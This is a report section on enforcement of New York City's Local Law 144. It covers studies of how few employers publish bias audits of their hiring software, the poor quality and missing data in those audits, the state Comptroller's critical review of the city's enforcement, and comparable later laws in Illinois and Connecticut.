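In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

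| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs listed in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs listed there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. Most employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to employers of hourly workers. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search. The share of the sample that had published an audit, 5%, is therefore probably higher than the share among similar employers generally.

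The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have withheld an unfavourable audit, posted one where the students didn't look, or sent its notices by email or post. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Wright and colleagues could therefore count the employers that complied, but not the total number that were required to. They call this situation "null compliance".

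The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York.

The published results were mostly favourable. The 18 employers had posted 13 different reports, and only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers publish favourable audits and withhold the others. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the software. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This is fairly strong evidence that some employers withhold audits, but nobody knows how many do.

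### Interviews with auditors

The remarks about unpublished audits come from *Auditing Work* (2024). Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for the paper between July 2023 and January 2024. They had sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined. Most of the auditors they interviewed approved of the law's aims but did not think it worked well.

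Auditors often had trouble getting data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but vendors often hold the records, and they worried about exposing trade secrets or applicants' personal details. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also limited access. Some employers had never asked applicants about race or sex, and a few argued that not having this information made bias impossible.

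Auditors reported that some people filled gaps in the data on race and sex by guessing from names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. The rules also contain so little about sampling that, according to one interviewee, a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results.

The interviewees offered four kinds of service, and some offered more than one:

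- preparing a company for an audit, for instance by organising its data
- carrying out the audit and writing the report
- advising the company on how to reduce any bias
- certifying that somebody else's audit was done properly

The interviewees disagreed about who could legitimately call themselves an auditor. Some thought they could advise a client and still judge its software independently, and one said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audits. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two of them did not call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Two interviewees noted that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no such rule. Some employers had let another department of the same company do the audit, which seems to conflict with the law's ban on auditors who work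 for the employer.

These accounts are good evidence of what auditors encountered, but auditors have a financial interest in criticising the law's exemptions, because a broader law would bring them more clients.

### Reading the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The reports contained 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real decisions and 16% used test data. For the other 9%, the researchers couldn't tell which was used.

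Some of the test data was worthless. In at least one case, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which tends to give every group a ratio close to 1 whatever the software does. Other test data gave exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Audits based on real decisions were often hard to interpret because they pooled records from different employers or jobs. A reader usually couldn't tell how many of the records came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports on the sites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses of HireVue's tools. The rules may allow this, but readers can learn little about any one employer from such a report. The researchers couldn't identify the job for 62% of audits. Pooling jobs can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as the pymetrics records showed.

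Gerchick and colleagues found that just over half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' much lower figure, 2.3%, is the share of all ratios that were below 0.8, not the share of audits containing one. A full audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and 14 combinations of the two. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample, which included audits posted by vendors.

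All the low ratios were for racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. A ratio above 1 is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, yet 54% of audits reported one. Auditors had often disagreed about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate.

Missing data makes even the correct ratios uncertain. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If n members of a group applied, the software selected a of them, and x further applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

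a/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x).

A group's selection rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the software rejected them all, and highest if the software selected them all. Suppose it selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 30 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate could be anywhere from 35% (45/130) to 58% (75/130). With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.15.

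By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could reduce the uncertainty by also reporting how many of the unknown applicants the software selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. If the software selected 15 of the 30 unknown applicants in the example, the women's rate must be between 39% and 52%.

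A published audit can therefore show what ratios a tool produced on a particular set of records. A low ratio is a good reason to ask questions, but an employer may still be using the tool unfairly if the ratio is high. Some companies claimed more than their audits could show. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were not influenced by "any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

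### The Comptroller's audit of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been "ineffective". The fullest account used here is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under this law and carried out the ones with the repeated HireVue results.

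The department had reviewed 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as having published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

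The 17 problems are potential violations, and one company may account for several. They concern only employers that had published something, so they don't show how many others should have.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, with questions about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

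In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is weak evidence of compliance, because the department would have received few complaints even if violations were common. Applicants rarely know that software has assessed them, and most test complaints were misrouted.

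The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and reviews that include interviews and demonstrations of the software. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. It would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

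The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department also had a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making was one of its priorities. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. These changes make stricter enforcement of Local Law 144 more likely, but the department's priorities also include pricing and subscriptions.

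### Why the results have been weak

The small number of audits and their poor quality are separate problems, and probably have different causes.

The law's definition seems to be the best explanation for the small number. Almost all the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said they were exempt, and several auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law left too much room for interpretation about which software it covers. When the department consulted on the rules, civil society groups asked it to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use the test to exempt themselves. Vendors and other companies wanted to keep the test, and the department did. Because the test depends on how much weight recruiters give to a score, nobody can apply it by examining the software.

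However, the employers may be right that they are exempt. The exemption applies if recruiters read every résumé and treat the score as one factor among several. The count would then be low because the law covers few employers, rather than because many are breaking it.

Employers also have a legal reason not to publish their audit results. A single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case that costs far more. The law does not protect employers who publish from such a case. Light enforcement further reduces the risk of not publishing. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare.

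Wright and colleagues wrote that the law did not let the department investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it could and rarely did. The department's review of the 32 companies is the clearest evidence that enforcement itself was poor, because the audits were already public and the department didn't need a better definition or a vendor's cooperation to spot the problems.

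Poor access to data mainly affects the quality of audits. It helps explain the pooled records, the test data and the unknown applicants, but not why so many employers consider themselves exempt. The choice of measure matters too. Even with good data, an auditor could follow every rule and still report a ratio that uses the wrong cutoff and combines different jobs, without any evidence that the software measures ability. Auditors can do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for audits under this law that cover the company's governance and risk assessment as well as the required ratios.

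The city could find out whether exemptions or violations explain most of the missing audits by picking employers at random from those with no published audit, asking what software they use, and checking how recruiters weigh its output. The department has agreed to use interviews and demonstrations, but so far only in a system that relies mainly on complaints.

### What the law has achieved

Before 2023, employers rarely published selection rates for their hiring software. Researchers now have a public dataset of 116 audits, with figures for combinations of race and sex. About half of these audits include a ratio that would justify a closer look, so some employers and vendors published unflattering results. Outsiders can also use the data to compare tools, auditors and years, although the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

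The law may also have changed how companies behave before they publish anything. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through stages like those of grief, from denial to acceptance, when they saw their results. The law also led some companies to write down for the first time what their software did. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their tools and ask whether they need them.

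No one knows whether the rule has made applicants better off. An employer that stops using a biased program may go back to recruiters who are more biased, and no law requires it to publish those recruiters' selection rates. A job seeker who reads an audit therefore can't compare the software with human recruiters. Applicants usually have no right to a human reviewer either, though employers must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, for example for a disability.

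### Later laws with other duties

Two later state laws on hiring software do not require outside audits. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have been liable if their use of AI has a discriminatory effect on a protected group, and they may not use postcodes as a substitute for protected traits. They must also tell employees when they use AI for employment decisions, though Washington Legal Foundation reports that the state has postponed the detailed rules.

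Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, is partly based on the framework of New York's. It covers software whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, which could include a score that counts no more than other criteria. Employers must tell people what the software is for, what data it uses and where the data came from, but they need not commission an audit. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers a reason to test their software but not to publish the results.
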